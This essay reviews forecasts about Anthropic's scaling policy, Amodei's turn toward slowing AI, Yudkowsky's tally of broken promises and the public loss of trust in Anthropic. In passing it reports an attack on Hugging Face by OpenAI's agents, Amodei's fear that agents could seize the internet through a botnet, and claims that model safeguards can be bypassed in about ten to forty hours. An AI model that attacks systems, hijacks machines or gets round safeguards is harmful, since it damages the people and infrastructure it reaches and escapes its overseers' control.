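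In 2023 Greenblatt thought it seemed "pretty doable" for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to cut the risk about fivefold. He believed developers could build reasonably good tests for the ASL-3 and ASL-4 levels, and could tell when the risk of catastrophe passed 1 percent without being extremely cautious. Anthropic later had difficulty ruling dangerous biological abilities in or out, which counts against that confidence.

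His 60 percent forecast about ASL-4 can't be scored. It applied only if nothing triggered ASL-3 within two years, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 after about nineteen months. On the looser question of whether Anthropic would do the ASL-4 work before ASL-3 applied, the answer is mostly no, because it had defined some of the tests but not the safeguards.

The commenter disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's argument and conceded only that Habryka's earlier views had held up better. That limited concession is more informative than a complete change of mind, but readers can't tell which belief changed without the promised explanation.

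Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their safety policies, and that stricter text would produce better conduct. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do good work first, and rivals to copy the parts that outsiders can see. If he is right, other companies should start publishing risk reports about as thorough as Anthropic's. He gave no date, but outsiders could easily compare the reports.

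### Amodei changes his position on slowing down

By September 2026, Dario Amodei was urging companies to slow down, though in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He had argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed down, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement.

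He gave two worries as his reasons, AI's role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both worries had arisen since January, so he was responding to new evidence.

Both developments make a slowdown more desirable, but neither makes it easier to enforce in China, which was Amodei's objection in January. He seems to have kept much of that doubt, since he proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". His view of American companies may have changed most, because he now thinks they can slow down together without giving up America's lead.

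Amodei also defended his opposition to the pause proposed in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. That argument is reasonable for 2023 but much weaker for January 2026, when companies were already selling models that worked as agents.

In his new forecast, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027. But he wrote only that the agents "could" do this, so if nothing happens, he can credit better safeguards. Evaluators could test the underlying claim by measuring how many machines such agents can hijack on an isolated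 network.

Anthropic also changed its plans by admitting outside evaluators and later delaying a training run. Forecasters expect the delay to gain only days. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. That prediction will be easier to judge in 2027, when outsiders can see whether Anthropic kept its waiting period for new models after a rival pulled ahead.

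Karpf also observes that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who already consider him the responsible one see leadership in it, while those who consider him a huckster see more salesmanship. Either group could partly correct for this by writing down in advance what Anthropic would have to do to change their minds.

### Does weak political will count more against a pause?

Karnofsky acknowledges that political support for slowing AI fell well short of his hopes, and that some of the original hopes for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) now look untenable. But he thinks this should lower expectations even more for movements that want a pause now. If governments would not adopt a rule that applies only once AI becomes dangerous, he sees little chance that they would have halted AI development immediately.

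How much each side should change its mind depends on what it expected. Suppose pause campaigners had given a 10 percent chance that some government would impose a slowdown by the end of 2026, while supporters of RSPs had given a 50 percent chance to a law requiring conditional pauses. If neither happens, the supporters of RSPs should revise their views more, because the campaigners already thought failure was 90 percent likely. The campaigners' plan may still be the less promising one.

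Habryka says he never expected much support, and that by early 2026 support was close to or slightly above his median expectation from 2023, which he was recalling from memory. He admitted one error about timing. Two years earlier, he would have said that the capabilities he now expected in early 2027 were more than three years away.

He also rejected Karnofsky's comparison. He had not wanted people to spend the past three years demanding an immediate global pause, and thought a short one would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses easier. His alternative was a range of measures that slow AI directly:

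- making developers liable for harm
- taxing AI chips
- temporarily banning new data centres
- requiring extensive audits

By his count, members of Congress who worry about AI had proposed many more measures like these than conditional ones. He had heard no workable proposal for connecting a capability test to a law.

Karnofsky answered that he had seen little progress on slowing AI by any method, while testing models and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave and contributed to some of the laws that passed. The three state laws are evidence for his view, since all of them build on company safety frameworks. The proposals are better evidence for Habryka's view, particularly the bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar introduced seven months after this exchange.

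SB 1047 is hard to classify. Habryka counts it as direct regulation because of its liability rules, and says it did not depend on capability tests. But its ban on releasing dangerous models came close to a conditional pause. Supporters of either approach could claim the bill as a near success, but they would have to explain the governor's veto.

### Does Yudkowsky count his misses?

After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in its Responsible Scaling Policy at all. Mowshowitz quotes him on thezvi asking people who want to judge his cynicism to "tally only how things *end up*" and not count promises that are not yet due. Yudkowsky also wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies break every promise to do something safe and expensive later, "as soon as the bill comes due".

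Yudkowsky did allow one exception. Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. In Yudkowsky's telling, Hassabis kept his side of the bargain and Google did not. So Yudkowsky does count the counterexamples he remembers, but a list made from memory will probably leave some out, because a company that quietly keeps a promise doesn't make the news.

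His rule for counting also favours cynics, because it records a broken promise immediately but a kept one only when its term ends. Suppose ten companies each promise to maintain a safeguard for five years, and two drop it in the first year. After that year the tally shows two promises broken and none kept, although eight companies are still doing what they said. A fairer tally would record how long each promise has lasted and what the company has given up so far to keep it.

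Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards may count against Yudkowsky's prediction. The company promised them in 2023 and paid to implement them in 2025, though it narrowed the security standard just before it took effect. He could reply that the safeguards were not expensive, but he would need to say in advance how much a promise must cost to count, because otherwise he could classify every kept promise as cheap.

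A reader of Mowshowitz's post looked for evidence that Yudkowsky had called the RSP empty in advance and found none. The closest statements by Yudkowsky and MIRI made the weaker claim that company policies and tests were insufficient. In one, Yudkowsky even seemed to credit Anthropic with being the only company willing to keep testing a model as it grew more capable. Another reader remembered him making clear predictions of this kind at a 2024 conference, in front of more than thirty people.

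The first reader accepted that Yudkowsky had probably held the view, but wanted written predictions before treating him as a good forecaster. The reader was right to separate the two, because several witnesses could confirm that he was sceptical but would be much less likely to remember his exact words, his level of confidence, or the other predictions he made that day.

Other critics left better evidence that their doubts predated Anthropic's policy change. Mowshowitz had bet against a pause on the public prediction market. Habryka, who opened that market, says he repeatedly told people that Anthropic would rewrite its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. In November 2025, three months before the new policy, Mikhail Samin argued in a post that the company was untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

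Habryka was less accurate about how this would happen. In 2023 he thought companies would avoid real commitments because they could not later take them back. Anthropic did leave ASL-4 vague, as he noticed at the time, but its central promise to pause was fairly clear, and the company still took it back.

In 2026 Habryka wrote that anyone could get past the safeguards of basically any model in about ten hours, and cited a case involving a chemical weapon. Thomas pointed out that Anthropic's strongest filters did not yet cover chemical weapons, and the testers' later method for biology took about 40 hours. Habryka replied that he might be wrong and would think about it further.

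### Who lost trust in Anthropic?

How much trust Anthropic lost when it changed its policy depended on how people saw the company before. Those who never trusted it had little trust to lose. One reader who disliked the change wrote that it was already "priced in".

Suppose people think a trustworthy company would drop such a promise 30 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 90 percent of the time. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Anthropic was trustworthy should then be only 75 percent sure. Someone who was 50 percent sure should drop to 25 percent, and someone who was 10 percent sure should drop to about 4 percent. The undecided lose the most confidence, and they may never have written about Anthropic.

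Some people had based wider plans on Anthropic's assurances. Habryka says he warned people many times that China would steal any very powerful American model, and they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it had to be possible. Anyone who favoured racing China because of that commitment lost an important premise when Anthropic dropped it. Karnofsky accepted that such accounts were probably partly true, but was surprised at how rarely people specified who had promised what and who had relied on it.

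The same event also moved people in opposite directions. David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known online as davidad, thought in 2024 that voluntary slowdowns might lead to an international agreement. By 2026 he no longer thought so and had concluded that racing was the right choice. Rob Bensinger of MIRI became more cynical, writing that he might have predicted the companies' behaviour better if he had assumed their staff were more prone to rationalise breaking promises. Both said which belief they had changed, but neither made a forecast that could show the new belief to be wrong.

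The largest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

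The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, along with people who want AI to advance faster. They are very unlikely to have all lost trust in Anthropic for the same reason, and some had never trusted it. In February, Tegmark had mocked Anthropic's broken promises, while Pinker has long doubted that AI threatens human survival. The statement therefore shows that distrust of Anthropic was widespread, but it is little evidence of how many people had changed their minds.

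In 2023 Habryka feared that safety researchers would soon depend so heavily on AI companies that few could object. More than 1,000 people signed an objection, which counts somewhat against that prediction. A better test would be to count how many of the signers worked for AI companies or relied on their money.

Defenders of Anthropic had answered a similar charge in February. One cited its support for regulation, its experiments with outside review and its opposition to a ban on state AI laws as evidence that it did not want to leave safety to companies. A critic replied that none of this would force Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, the only decision that mattered to him. The defender and the critic were applying different standards. Anthropic had the best safety grade among its competitors in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but it could still fall short of what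 the signers would call safe.

A survey could measure the loss of trust more directly by asking the same people about several companies at different times. It would need to include people who had taken or refused jobs at Anthropic, since they had the most reason to study its promises. A survey started now would have to ask people to recall how much they trusted the company before February 2026, and many who feel betrayed or vindicated will probably misremember.
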